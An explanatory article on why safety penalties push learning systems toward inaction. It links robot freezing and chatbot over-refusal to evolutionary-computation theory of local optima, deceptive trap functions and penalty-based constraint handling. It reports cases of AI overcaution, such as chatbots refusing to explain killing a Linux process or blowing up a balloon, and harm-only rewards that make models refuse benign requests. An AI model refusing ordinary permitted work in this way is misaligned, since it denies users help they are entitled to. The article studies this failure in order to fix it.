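# How safety penalties can trap learners in inaction and over-refusal

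## What does it mean for a learner to be trapped in doing nothing?

Machine-learning systems that learn from penalties sometimes stop doing their task. A robot that loses points for every collision may learn to stand still, and a chatbot that loses points for every harmful answer may refuse harmless questions. Doing nothing avoids the penalty but also forgoes whatever reward the task would have earned. Engineers often say that such a system is stuck in a "local optimum", a solution that is better than any similar one but not the best overall. Evolutionary computation, which searches for good designs by imitating natural selection, has a body of theory about searches that go wrong in this way. That theory may or may not apply to overcautious robots and chatbots, because a local optimum is only one possible reason they stay inactive.

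### Rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that links readings to actions. In general, a policy gives the probability, written π(a | s), of taking action a in situation s. At first the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. Training then raises the probability of actions that tend to be followed by more reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards count less.

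That aim doesn't include safety. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a robot that learns fast by crashing repeatedly may earn a high total reward and still be unacceptable. Designers commonly address this in one of two ways, both described in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). They subtract something from the reward whenever the system does something unsafe, or they set a limit that the policy has to respect. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) formulate the second approach as maximising expected reward J(π) while keeping expected cost J_C(π) at or below a threshold β. This section calls both approaches "safety penalties". If inaction has zero cost, a policy that does nothing has J_C = 0 and meets any limit a designer could choose.

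Suppose the thermostat also loses 10 points for every step above 80°F. A beginner that flips the switch at random will sometimes overheat the room and end up with a negative score. A competent controller earns close to a point per step. A thermostat that leaves the heater off in a cold house always scores zero. Doing nothing therefore scores better than the beginner but worse than the competent controller, and a learner improving from a negative score may learn to do nothing before it learns to control the temperature.

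The rewards in a real design follow the same pattern. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) trained a navigation policy in simulation to steer a 25 cm walking robot through a maze. The policy earned up to 50 points for progress along the route and 100 for reaching the exit, and lost half a point for each contact with a wall. During the first 200 rounds of training, the robot kept hitting walls and the mean reward was around −0.5, so standing still would have scored better. To discourage "standing still to avoid collision penalties", they added a bonus of 0.02 per step for moving forward, which means 25 steps offset one collision. They also kept the collision penalty moderate, because a harsh one makes the policy avoid walls and never learn to pass through the gaps. By about round 800, the simulated robot was solving the maze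 almost every time.

*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar precaution for a car-like robot that has to get out of a dead end. The robot loses 100 points for a collision and 500 for a crash, but it also gets a small reward for any movement, which "discourages freezing". In both cases the designers expected the problem, which is weaker evidence than a robot that actually froze.

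### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply, and the whole reply usually gets one score. Unlike the thermostat, which starts from scratch, the model has already learned to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Its developers then turn it into an assistant in stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns by imitating these examples, so it doesn't try out answers of its own or get penalized for them.

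Reinforcement learning comes after fine-tuning. In the recipe Lambert describes, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The chatbot then produces several replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely but penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from the starting model. Safety training can supplement or replace the reward model with a harm judge, a program that rates how dangerous a reply is. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company combined the two stages for GPT-5. It fine-tuned the model on examples that reason about written safety rules, then trained it with a reward that penalises unsafe replies according to their severity and also credits helpfulness.

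Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The best-known example involves "killing" a computer process, which means stopping a running program and is routine for system administrators. Lambert reproduces an early chatbot's reply declining to explain how to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal in 2023. Such refusals have since become less prominent. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' choice of data and the standing instructions given to a deployed chatbot also matter.

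### Why inaction is easy to find

A robot can stand still anywhere, and a language model can answer any prompt with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes refusal statements as short and often formulaic. A useful answer to a delicate question takes many well-chosen words, which differ from question to question. A model that has already imitated a few hundred refusals also gives the "I'm sorry" sentence a high probability before trial and error begins, so it appears early and often among the replies the judge scores.

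*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts safety with mathematics. A harmful prompt has countless harmless replies, whereas a math problem usually has a single correct answer. In the paper, a judge gives each reply a score between 0 and 1 in several categories of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reply earns the full reward of 1; otherwise it earns 1 minus the highest score. Under a rule like this, a model asked for a Molotov cocktail recipe can earn the full reward by apologizing, remarking that cocktails are sweet, or giving an empty reply.

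In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its maximum, the replies got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests as well. The judge was working as intended, since it measured harm and a refusal contains none, but nothing scored usefulness. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes this kind of training as typically using a single safety-based reward for both the model's reasoning and its final answer.

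### Peaks and basins

Evolutionary search works on a population of candidate solutions. A program gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. Selection keeps the better candidates, mutation makes small random changes to copies of them, and the cycle repeats. Many versions also combine parts of two candidates. The method needs only the scores, with no information about which direction of change would improve them.

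Researchers picture the process as movement over a fitness landscape, where height represents fitness. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) defines a landscape as a set of possible solutions, a function that scores them, and a rule that determines which solutions are neighbours. If the solutions are strings of zeros and ones, neighbours usually differ in one digit. A local optimum is a solution with no better neighbour, and the global optimum is the best solution overall. Whether a solution is a local optimum depends on the neighbour rule as much as on the scores, because a solution that can't be improved by changing one digit might be improved by changing two together.

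Take a robot with two switches, one for walking and one for steering around walls, and give the four combinations invented scores:

| Walks | Steers | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | stands still | 0 |
| no | yes | turns on the spot | −1 |
| yes | no | walks into walls | −5 |
| yes | yes | reaches the exit | 100 |

Suppose a search flips one switch at a time, always picks the flip that leads to the higher score, and stops when neither flip would improve the score. If it starts in the first row, it never leaves, because standing still is a local optimum, even though a policy worth 100 is two flips away. If it starts in either of the middle rows, it moves to the policy that reaches the exit, which scores 100, rather than to standing still, which scores 0. A mutation that flips both switches at once could also reach that policy from the first row.

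An optimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which local search ends at that optimum. In the table, the basin for standing still contains one starting point and the basin for reaching the exit contains three, so most starts lead to the exit. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) points to the opposite case, where the global optimum has a tiny basin and local search will have difficulty finding it, however high its value. Theorists build artificial landscapes called trap functions to have this property.

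A learner can also be stuck in a local optimum while still moving. Singh and Makhabel explain that if the maze robot's reward had depended only on its straight-line distance to the exit, the robot would have walked up to the nearest wall and pressed against it, because the route around the wall first leads away from the exit. They rewarded progress through ten waypoints instead.

### Four causes of the same behaviour

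A learner that does nothing may be doing it for any of four reasons:

- Inaction is the best policy under the reward given, and no policy within the learner's reach would score higher.
- Inaction is a local optimum: a better policy exists, but no small change away from inaction raises the score.
- Learning out of inaction is too slow: small changes would raise the score, but training makes them at such a low rate that it ends first.
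- Refusal spreads from harmful prompts to similar harmless ones, because the model has tied refusing to features that both share.

An experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the first three. Its simulated agent can solve a maze for a reward of 1 or retreat to a nearby safe square for 0.4. Hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, its average reward is also q, so retreating earns more on average while q is below 0.4. In that range, an agent that could improve with practice and one that couldn't look identical from outside, because both retreat. Retreat is the right policy for an agent that could never get q above 0.4, but it is a local optimum for one that succeeds one time in ten today and could reach nine in ten with practice, because attempting more often lowers that agent's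 score until q passes 0.4.

In the runs, two standard reinforcement-learning methods drove the agent to retreat every time within a few updates. Arora and colleagues prove a result that suggests the agent stays stuck because learning becomes slow. As the probability p of any one outcome approaches 1, the gradient, which training uses to change the policy, shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − p. An agent that retreats 99.9% of the time has few successes to learn from. In the simplest model, with one adjustable weight for each of the three outcomes, raising the weight on success always improves the expected reward, even when the agent almost always retreats. The agent in this model is therefore not at a local optimum, but it improves too slowly to escape in the time available. In the maze, the agent must also learn the skill, so slow learning and a local optimum may both keep it retreating.

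In landscape theory, too, a search can fail because its progress is slow, without being stuck anywhere. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) restates a known result about landscapes whose scores depend on interactions between at most two variables. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum in all such landscapes.

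Mani and colleagues describe an agent that had to cross a small island without stepping into the water. After early penalties, it shuttled between two or three squares near the start, which they attribute to a local optimum. This counts as doing nothing, even though the agent kept moving.

Refusal can spread to harmless requests without any penalty. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The model then refused to explain how to blow up a house, but also how to blow up a balloon, because it had learned to react to the wording. It cannot have started refusing as a way to escape punishment, since the training used no rewards or trial and error.

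### From bit strings to chatbots

Applying evolutionary theory to language models is an analogy that needs testing. The landscapes in the proofs are mostly sets of bit strings, with an exact rule for which strings are neighbours. Chatbot developers usually use gradients to adjust billions of continuous numbers in a single model, and it is not obvious which policies should count as neighbours. A chatbot's score is also an average over many prompts, so the chatbot can be overcautious with chemistry questions and still answer cooking questions freely.

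Some evidence suggests that this picture applies at least partly to language models. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) sets up a toy problem with two reward peaks, worth 0.6 and 1.0, and starts the policy near the lower one. Ordinary training settled at 0.6, while training that gave enough extra weight to the best outcomes reached 1.0. The paper compares this to fine-tuning, where a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few kinds of reply. But the experimenters chose to start the policy near the lower peak. Showing that an overcautious chatbot is trapped in the same way would require finding a more helpful policy that scores higher under the same reward used in training, and showing that the small steps towards it score lower.

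## What is a deceptive landscape, and what do trap functions prove?

A landscape is deceptive when following improvements leads a search away from the global optimum. The idea comes from work on genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of zeros and ones. Its original definition is about average scores rather than single steps. If strings that share some feature with the best string score worse on average than strings that lack it, a search that learns from averages will drop a feature it needs. Trap functions have this property and are simple enough that theorists can calculate how long a search will take to escape.

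### From schemas to deception

Besides selection and mutation, a genetic algorithm uses crossover, which swaps pieces between pairs of strings. Forrest and Mitchell (1993), in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, set out the standard account of why this should work. The account uses schemas, which are patterns such as 1\*0\*, where an asterisk can stand for either digit. Every string matches many schemas at once, so scoring a population also gives rough estimates of many schemas' average scores. The estimates are best for schemas that fix few digits, because more strings match them. About half of a random population begins with 1, but hardly any string matches a pattern that fixes twenty digits. According to the "building blocks hypothesis", a genetic algorithm first finds good schemas with few fixed digits, and crossover then combines them into longer ones.

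That account also implies a way to make the algorithm fail. In a 1980 dissertation, Bethke constructed functions in which some schemas with few fixed digits have low averages but contain the best string. David Goldberg later named such functions deceptive. In 1987 he introduced the "minimal deceptive problem", the smallest case in which this can happen, which needs only two bits.

The robot with separate switches for walking and steering can illustrate deception. It originally scores 0 for standing still, −1 for turning on the spot, −5 for walking into walls and 100 for reaching the exit. These scores are not deceptive, because the average is 47.5 with walking switched on and −0.5 with it off. If the reward for reaching the exit is cut to 3, reaching the exit is still the best outcome, but the average with walking on falls to −1, below the −0.5 with it off. A search that set the walking switch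 by its average would therefore turn it off. It would still turn steering on, which averages 1, compared with −2.5 when off.

With two bits, at most one of these comparisons can favour the wrong value. Suppose 11 is the best string and both comparisons favour 0. Then f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11), and f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11). Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives f(00) > f(11), which contradicts the assumption that 11 is best.

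A function of only three bits can make every comparison between schemata misleading. Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, credit Goldberg with the first such function and define the property in general. A function with a single best string is fully deceptive if, for any choice of fixed positions short of all of them, the schema with the highest average contains the best string's exact opposite. If the best string is 1111, for example, then whichever one, two or three positions are fixed, the average must be highest when they are all set to 0.

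### The four-bit trap

David Ackley introduced the trap function in 1987. Its score depends only on u, the number of ones in the string. Laredo, Fernandes and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Genetic Algorithms Performance via Deterministic Population Shrinkage*, give the general formula for a string of n bits:

- a(z − u)/z when u is at most z
- b(u − z)/(n − z) when u is greater than z

Here a is the score of the local optimum, b is the score of the global optimum, and z is the number of ones at which the slope changes direction. With n = 4, a = 3, b = 4 and z = 3, the scores for zero to four ones are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4. Each of the first three ones lowers the score by 1, and the fourth raises it from 0 to 4.

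The average for strings beginning with 0 comes from eight strings. One of them has no ones and scores 3, three have a single one and score 2, three have two ones and score 1, and one has three ones and scores 0. The total is 12 and the average 1.5. The strings beginning with 1 total 9, even with the 4 points for 1111, and average 1.125. Fixing more digits gives the same verdict:

| Digits fixed | Average with zeros | Average with ones |
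|---|---|---|
| one | 0\*\*\*: 1.5 | 1\*\*\*: 1.125 |
| two | 00\*\*: 2 | 11\*\*: 1.25 |
| three | 000\*: 2.5 | 111\*: 2 |

Mixed patterns do no better. Patterns that fix one 0 and one 1, such as 01\*\*, average 1, and 001\* averages 1.5. Which positions are fixed doesn't matter, because the score depends only on the number of ones. Every comparison between patterns that fix only some of the bits therefore favours 0000 over 1111.

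Flipping single bits can also lead a search away from the best string, 1111. A search that flips one bit at a time and always chooses the flip that most improves the score reaches 1111 only if it starts there or at one of the four strings with three ones. From the other 11 of the 16 strings, it ends at 0000. In a 20-bit version of the same trap, only 21 of the 1,048,576 strings lead to the best one.

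Deb and Goldberg published their analysis of traps in 1993. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) restated conditions sufficient for full deception in any function of the number of ones. With the best string placed at all ones, the most demanding condition is f(0) + f(1) > f(n − 1) + f(n), where f(u) is the score for u ones. The score of the all-zeros string plus that of a neighbour must exceed the score of the best string plus that of one of its neighbours. In the four-bit trap the sums are 3 + 2 = 5 and 0 + 4 = 4, so the condition holds. The three-bit version, with scores 2, 1, 0 and 3, gives 3 on both sides. The two-bit version, with scores 1, 0 and 2, fails. Laredo and colleagues accordingly treat the four-bit trap as deceptive, the two-bit trap as non-deceptive, and the three-bit trap as a borderline case.

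The same condition limits how high the best string can score. If 1111 scored 5 instead of 4, 000\* and 111\* would have the same average. If it scored 100, strings beginning with 1 would average about 13, and no comparison of averages would favour 0000 over 1111. But a search that flips one bit at a time would still end at 0000 from the same 11 starting points, because the other scores haven't changed. Misleading averages and local optima are therefore separate obstacles, and Rana (1999) treats them separately in *Examining the Role of Local Optima and Schema Processing in Genetic Search*.

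### How long an escape takes

Runtime theory is the study of how many candidates an algorithm must score, on average, before it finds the global optimum. Most of the results for traps concern the (1+1) EA, one of the simplest evolutionary algorithms. As *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the algorithm starts with a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so one bit flips on average. The copy replaces the original if it scores at least as well. The "1+1" in the name refers to one parent and one child.

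The (1+1) EA can turn any string into any other in a single step, because any set of bits has some chance of flipping together. It therefore always finds the optimum eventually. A step flips k particular bits with probability 1/n^k and leaves the other n − k bits unchanged with probability at least about 0.37, so the expected wait for that jump is a small multiple of n^k steps.

On OneMax, the score is the number of ones, so flipping any single zero improves it. If m zeros remain, the chance of flipping only one of them and no other bit is at least m/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the wait for an improvement is at most en/m steps on average. Adding up these bounds as m falls from n to 1 gives en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like n log n. He, Chen and Yao (2012), in *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions*, work through the same sum for a close relative of OneMax with two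 optima.

Theorists define the function Trap as OneMax, except that the string of all zeros gets the highest score. It is the four-bit trap with zeros and ones swapped, extended to any length. The (1+1) EA almost always climbs to all ones first. Every other string except all zeros is worse, so the algorithm can then improve only by flipping all n bits in one step, which has a 1 in n^n chance of happening. Weise and colleagues note that the (1+1) EA needs at most about n^n steps on any function, so Trap is, up to a constant factor, as hard as a function can be for this algorithm.

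Jump lies between the two. *Fast Artificial Immune Systems* (Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani, 2018) describes it as identical to OneMax until only k ones are missing. After that, each additional one lowers the score, except the last, which produces the optimum, the string of all ones. A search that has reached the point where k ones are missing must flip all k bits together, which takes on the order of n to the power k steps when k is at least 2.

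For strings of 20 bits, these formulas give roughly the following numbers:

| Function | Bits that must flip at once | Growth with n | Expected steps, 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 1 | n log n | 130 |
| Jump, gap of 2 | 2 | n² | 1,000 |
| Jump, gap of 5 | 5 | n⁵ | 7 million |
| Trap | 20 | nⁿ | 10²⁶ |

At a billion steps per second, the run in the last row would take over three billion years. There are only about a million 20-bit strings, so guessing at random would find the optimum in about a million tries on average. On Trap, the (1+1) EA takes far longer than random guessing because nearly all the strings it tries are close to the wrong peak.

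The number of bits that must change together accounts for almost all of these differences. The height of the optimum has no effect, since the (1+1) EA only checks which of two strings scores higher. Raising the best score on Trap from slightly above the local optimum to a million times that would not shorten the wait.

Researchers often build test problems by joining many short traps and adding up their scores, which keeps the gaps narrow even when the string is long. If a 20-bit string consists of five four-bit traps, the (1+1) EA never has to flip more than four particular bits at once to improve. Correcting a given block that has settled at 0000 takes about 360,000 steps on average, which is slow but feasible, whereas escaping a single 20-bit trap would take far too many steps to be practical.

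### A different algorithm or encoding

These proofs hold for one algorithm. He and colleagues compare it with a variant that flips each bit with probability 1/2 instead of 1/n. Every child is then a completely random string, so the variant needs about 2ⁿ steps on any function with the same optima. With 20 bits, it would take about a million steps on either Trap or OneMax. The usual version would take about 10²⁶ steps on Trap and 130 on OneMax.

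He and colleagues also prove a more general result about algorithms that keep one string and replace it only with a better one. They measure a string's distance from the optimum by the expected time the algorithm needs to get there, rather than by the number of differing bits. If non-optimal strings always score lower the closer they are by this measure, the function is the hardest possible for that algorithm among all functions with the same optima. They call such a function deceptive. Because the distances depend on the algorithm, whether a function is deceptive does too. Given the easiest function for one algorithm, He and colleagues show how to construct another algorithm for which it is the hardest. They also show how to construct an algorithm for which another's hardest function is the easiest. The constructed algorithms are artificial, with mutation probabilities chosen to produce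 the result. The theorem therefore rules out a ranking of functions by difficulty that holds for every algorithm, but it doesn't show that difficulty differs this much between commonly used algorithms.

One example from He and colleagues looks more like a practical problem than Trap does. A knapsack can carry a weight of n. One item weighs n and is worth n, and each of the other n − 1 items weighs 1 and is worth 1. The best choice is the heavy item alone. A search that adds items one by one will usually fill the bag with small ones, worth n − 1 in total. To gain the last point, it must remove every small item and insert the heavy one in the same step, because the bag cannot hold the heavy item with anything else. They prove that this is the hardest case in its class for the (1+1) EA. A search that could also empty the bag and try one item in a single move would solve it quickly.

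Corus and colleagues propose an algorithm, Fast-IA, that happens to suit Trap. It is one of a family of algorithms modelled on the immune system, which mutate candidates much more heavily than usual. Fast-IA flips the bits of a string one after another in random order until it finds an improvement or has flipped them all. It scores the string with probability 1/e after the first flip and again after the last, and much less often in between. On a slope, the first flip often brings an improvement, and Fast-IA climbs about as fast as the (1+1) EA. At Trap's false peak, only the final flip brings an improvement, because it produces the exact opposite of the starting string, which is the global optimum. If Fast-IA scores the strings in between rarely enough, it solves Trap in about n log n steps, no slower in order of growth than OneMax.

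Fast-IA succeeds because the optimum lies in the one place it regularly checks, not because it can detect deception. If the optimum of a 20-bit problem differed from the false peak in 10 bits instead of 20, Fast-IA would pass through only one of the 184,756 strings at that distance on each attempt, and it would rarely score even that one. Corus and colleagues' analysis of Jump functions supports this. When the gap grows nearly in proportion to the string's length, Fast-IA takes exponential time, though much less than a standard evolutionary algorithm.

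Changing the encoding can have the same effect as changing the algorithm. Liepins and Vose construct a fully deceptive function for every string length above two. The three-bit version scores 5/6 for no ones, 1/3 for one, 0 for two and 1 for three. They then recode the strings by a fixed rule, under which 000 still stands for 000 but 001 stands for the old 111. The false peak and the global optimum, which were three flips apart, are now one flip apart. Every schema containing 001, now the best string, also has a higher average than its competitors. Liepins and Vose call such a function fully easy. The solutions and their scores are the same, but different strings represent them. Finding such a code for a new problem would be harder, because the people who designed this rule already knew where both peaks were.

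The effects of populations and crossover also vary. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, describe partially deceptive problems that are easy for a genetic algorithm with crossover and hard for a hill-climber that makes random changes. Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry, in *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, found the opposite pattern when they evolved small programs. They used traps of only three components each and switched mutation off, so the search could only recombine what it had. The number of programs it had to score appeared to grow exponentially with problem size, because recombination kept breaking up partial solutions. He and Yao (2013), in *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability*, prove that a larger population doesn't always save time on fully deceptive functions, and that the outcome depends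 on how the single-string algorithm used for comparison selects its survivors. Other methods change how candidates are selected. Frequency fitness assignment favours candidates whose scores have seldom come up, crowding makes new candidates compete with similar ones, and MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each kind.

### Is deception a good measure of difficulty?

During the late 1980s and early 1990s, deception became a central topic in the theory of genetic algorithms, and some researchers thought it had become too central. In *Deception Considered Harmful*, Grefenstette (1992) criticised the definition's underlying assumption, which he called the "static building block hypothesis". The averages in the four-bit trap give equal weight to all 16 strings. A genetic algorithm's population has such an even mixture only at the start, if at all. Selection then changes the population, and the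 averages with it.

The four-bit trap shows how much this can matter. A random population of 160 strings will contain about ten copies of 0000 and ten of 1111. If selection keeps only the best 20 strings, these survive. Strings beginning with 0 now average 3 and strings beginning with 1 average 4, so the comparison that was supposed to mislead the algorithm has reversed after one round. The objection has less force for longer traps, because the best string of a 40-bit trap would almost never appear in a random population of 160, so selection could not keep it.

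A problem can also be hard without being deceptive. Forrest and Mitchell reexamined a set of test functions on which Tanese had found that genetic algorithms did surprisingly badly. Each function is a sum of 32 terms, and in the version they studied, each term depends on eight of the string's 32 bits. Any two schemas that fix the same seven or fewer bits have equal averages, so comparing them neither misleads nor helps the search. In 20 runs the genetic algorithm never found the optimum, and its best strings scored about 12 percent below the maximum on average, compared with about 5 percent for simple hill-climbing. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, so that the terms overlapped less, the genetic algorithm found the optimum in 19 of 20 runs. The overlap seems to have caused much of the trouble. They conclude that a theory of difficulty has to consider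 several independent factors, not deception alone.

Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, propose an alternative measure, the correlation between a string's score and its distance from the global optimum. On OneMax the correlation is −1, since scores rise steadily as the distance shrinks. On the four-bit trap it is about +0.34, so scores tend to improve as the search moves away from the optimum. They report that the measure correctly identifies some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as hard. However, calculating it requires knowing where the global optimum is, which is what the search is meant to find. He et al. add that calculating such measures exactly usually takes exponential time.

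Defenders of deceptive functions can make a narrower claim. Ondas and colleagues describe them as adversarial tests, perhaps "the stiffest test" of an algorithm's performance, because an algorithm that can solve them should be able to solve other problems that are equally hard or easier. This can be true even if real problems aren't deceptive and deception doesn't explain every failure. But it assumes that problems can be ranked by difficulty, and He and colleagues show that the ranking changes with the algorithm. Fast-IA solves Trap by checking the opposite string, so its success there is little evidence of how it would do on another problem. Joined traps are a better test, because an algorithm has to discover which bits belong together.

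For overcautious trained systems, the most useful part of this theory is probably its account of how long a search takes to leave a false peak. If leaving requires k simultaneous changes, and the search makes each one rarely and independently, the expected wait grows exponentially with k, whether or not the schema averages are misleading.

### What a claim of deception must specify

To judge whether a training problem is deceptive, we must first specify the objective, the neighbours and the search rule. The objective is the score that training uses, including its penalties and the mix of situations it averages over, not what the designers would have liked to reward. Choosing different neighbours can turn a fully deceptive problem into an easy one, as the recoding by Liepins and Vose shows. The search rule covers how the learner proposes changes, which ones it keeps, and where it starts.

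A learner that adjusts probabilities, as most reinforcement learning does, shows why all three matter. Suppose it has to solve the four-bit trap and sets each bit to 1 independently with the same probability p. It scores 3 points minus the number of ones, except that 1111 earns 4 instead of −1, a difference of 5. Its expected score is 3 − 4p + 5p⁴. Gradient training moves p in the direction that raises this score. The slope is −4 + 20p³, so p falls if it starts below about 0.58 and rises if it starts above that. A learner that starts at 0.5 drifts towards 0000, and one that starts at 0.6 goes to 1111. The objective and the neighbours are the same in both cases, so the starting point alone decides whether the learner ends up in the trap.

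If the score of 1111 is raised to 100, the turning point falls to about 0.21, and the probability-adjusting learner that starts with even odds reaches 1111. The change makes no difference to a (1+1) EA at 0000, which must still flip all four bits at once. That takes 256 steps on average. A larger reward for success can therefore help one kind of learner and not another. It may also fail to help the probability-adjusting learner if p starts at 0.05. Similarly, a chatbot that has already imitated hundreds of refusals starts with a low probability of answering.

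## When is doing nothing a trap, and when is it what the reward asks for?

Suppose a learner can attempt each request or do nothing. A safe attempt earns 1, a harmful attempt earns −P, and doing nothing earns 0. If an attempt is harmful with probability q, it earns (1 − q) − qP on average, which is positive only when q is below 1/(1 + P). That threshold is 10% for P = 9 and 1% for P = 99. Above it, a learner that cannot tell safe requests from harmful ones earns the most on average by doing nothing, so better search would not find a better policy.

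A learner that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones does have a better policy than doing nothing. If a fifth of requests are harmful and P = 9, attempting everything earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 per request, while attempting only the harmless requests earns 0.8. Even imperfect judgement helps. If the learner can recognise cooking questions, and only 1% of those are harmful, attempting them earns an average of 0.9 each. A learner that sets a separate probability of attempting for each group it recognises cannot be trapped, because attempting more cooking questions raises its score whatever it does about chemistry, though it may learn slowly.

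Real reward functions rarely give exactly zero for doing nothing. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to reach a target in a maze, with a bonus of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 10 for falling into a hole or leaving the maze. The agent also lost 0.01 points per step, plus 0.01 for every unit of distance from the target. An agent that stood still one unit away for all 100 steps would lose about 2 points. If we ignore the small deductions along the way, trying for the target beats standing still once the chance of success exceeds 40%. With a penalty of 100, that threshold would be 89%. Pham and colleagues warn that low collision penalties can produce reckless movement and high ones can discourage exploration.

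### Two changes that pay off only together

Inaction can be a trap when a learner has to become both more skilled and more willing to act. With the penalty still at 9 and a fifth of requests still harmful, suppose the learner considers a request with probability p and, if it does, judges it correctly with probability a. It attempts every request it judges harmless, so its average score is p(0.8a − 1.8(1 − a)), or p(2.6a − 1.8).

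This score is negative whenever a is below 69%, so a learner with 50% accuracy gains by considering fewer requests. Once p reaches 0, accuracy no longer affects the score, and the learner has no incentive to become more accurate, even though it would earn 0.8 with p = 1 and a = 1.

Gradient training changes both numbers at once, raising a while p is above 0 and lowering p while a is below 69%. If the two change at equal rates and a starts at 50%, the learner becomes competent if p starts above 0.19 and ends up doing nothing if p starts below that. With a penalty of 99, the accuracy needed to break even rises to 96%, and p must start above 0.46 for the learner to become competent. The best policy still earns 0.8 because it never incurs the penalty, so the heavier penalty leaves the global optimum unchanged but makes more starting points lead to doing nothing.

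### Penalties in evolutionary search

Researchers in evolutionary computation have long dealt with a similar problem in constrained optimisation, where a solution must respect limits such as a maximum weight. Solutions that do so are called "feasible". Since an evolutionary algorithm ranks candidates by a single score, the usual approach is to subtract a penalty from that score for each violation. *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) traces the idea to Courant in the 1940s and surveys its many versions.

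A static penalty stays the same for a given violation throughout the search. A "death penalty" rejects every infeasible candidate. This takes little computation but discards any information about how close a rejected candidate came to being feasible. If a random first population contains no feasible candidates, they all score zero and selection has no basis for ranking them.

Coello Coello recommends the minimum penalty rule, which sets the penalty just high enough that breaking the limit brings no advantage. Too low a penalty lets the search waste time on infeasible solutions, while too high a penalty quickly drives the population well inside the feasible region, and it cannot get back to the boundary. One likely reason is that selection removes the many infeasible offspring of candidates near the boundary. This matters because the best solution often lies on the boundary. For example, the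 strongest bridge under a weight limit will usually use nearly all the weight allowed. But the rule is hard to apply because designers often don't know where the boundary is.

A policy that does nothing satisfies the safety constraint by the widest possible margin. The most helpful safe policy is probably close to the constraint's limit, since some requests it should answer closely resemble requests it should refuse.

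Heavy penalties can also cut off one feasible region from another. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, describe infeasible solutions as possible "bridges" between such regions. The robot with separate switches for walking and steering is a small example. Standing still and reaching the exit both avoid collisions, but a robot that learns to walk before it learns to steer will hit walls in between, so a death penalty would block that route.

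Several methods are meant to keep these bridges open. Some raise the penalty as the search goes on. An adaptive method by Bean and Hadj-Alouane lowers it when the best candidate has been feasible for several generations in a row and raises it when the best candidate has been infeasible for that long. Both kinds have settings that are hard to choose. Twenty years after Coello Coello's survey, *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) still lists premature convergence as a risk of penalties that change over time.

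Runarsson and Yao's method, stochastic ranking, avoids the need to choose a penalty size. It sorts the population by comparing neighbouring candidates. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective value wins. Otherwise, the objective alone decides with a fixed probability, and the amount of violation decides the rest of the time. They ran the method 30 times on each of 13 test problems and got the best results with a probability just under one half. At 0.45, it found the optimum in every run of a problem whose feasible region consists of many small, separate spheres. At 0, which acts like a heavy penalty because every feasible candidate beats every infeasible one, results were worse on six problems and about the same on the other seven. At 0.475, the search tolerated too much violation on one problem and found a feasible solution in only 6 of 30 runs. A later chapter on *constrained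 evolutionary optimization* attributes the method's success to its adding few local optima beyond those already in the objective.

Another approach is to keep two populations. In *On a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) genetic algorithm for constrained optimization*, Kimbrough, Koehler and colleagues (2008) breed feasible candidates for better objective values and infeasible ones for smaller violations. They point out that the infeasible population is free to explore the area around the boundary because it is not selected on the objective. Coello Coello describes a related method by Le Riche and colleagues, which ranks candidates once under a heavy penalty and once under a moderate one, then takes parents from the top of both lists. This method worked very well for designing layered materials.

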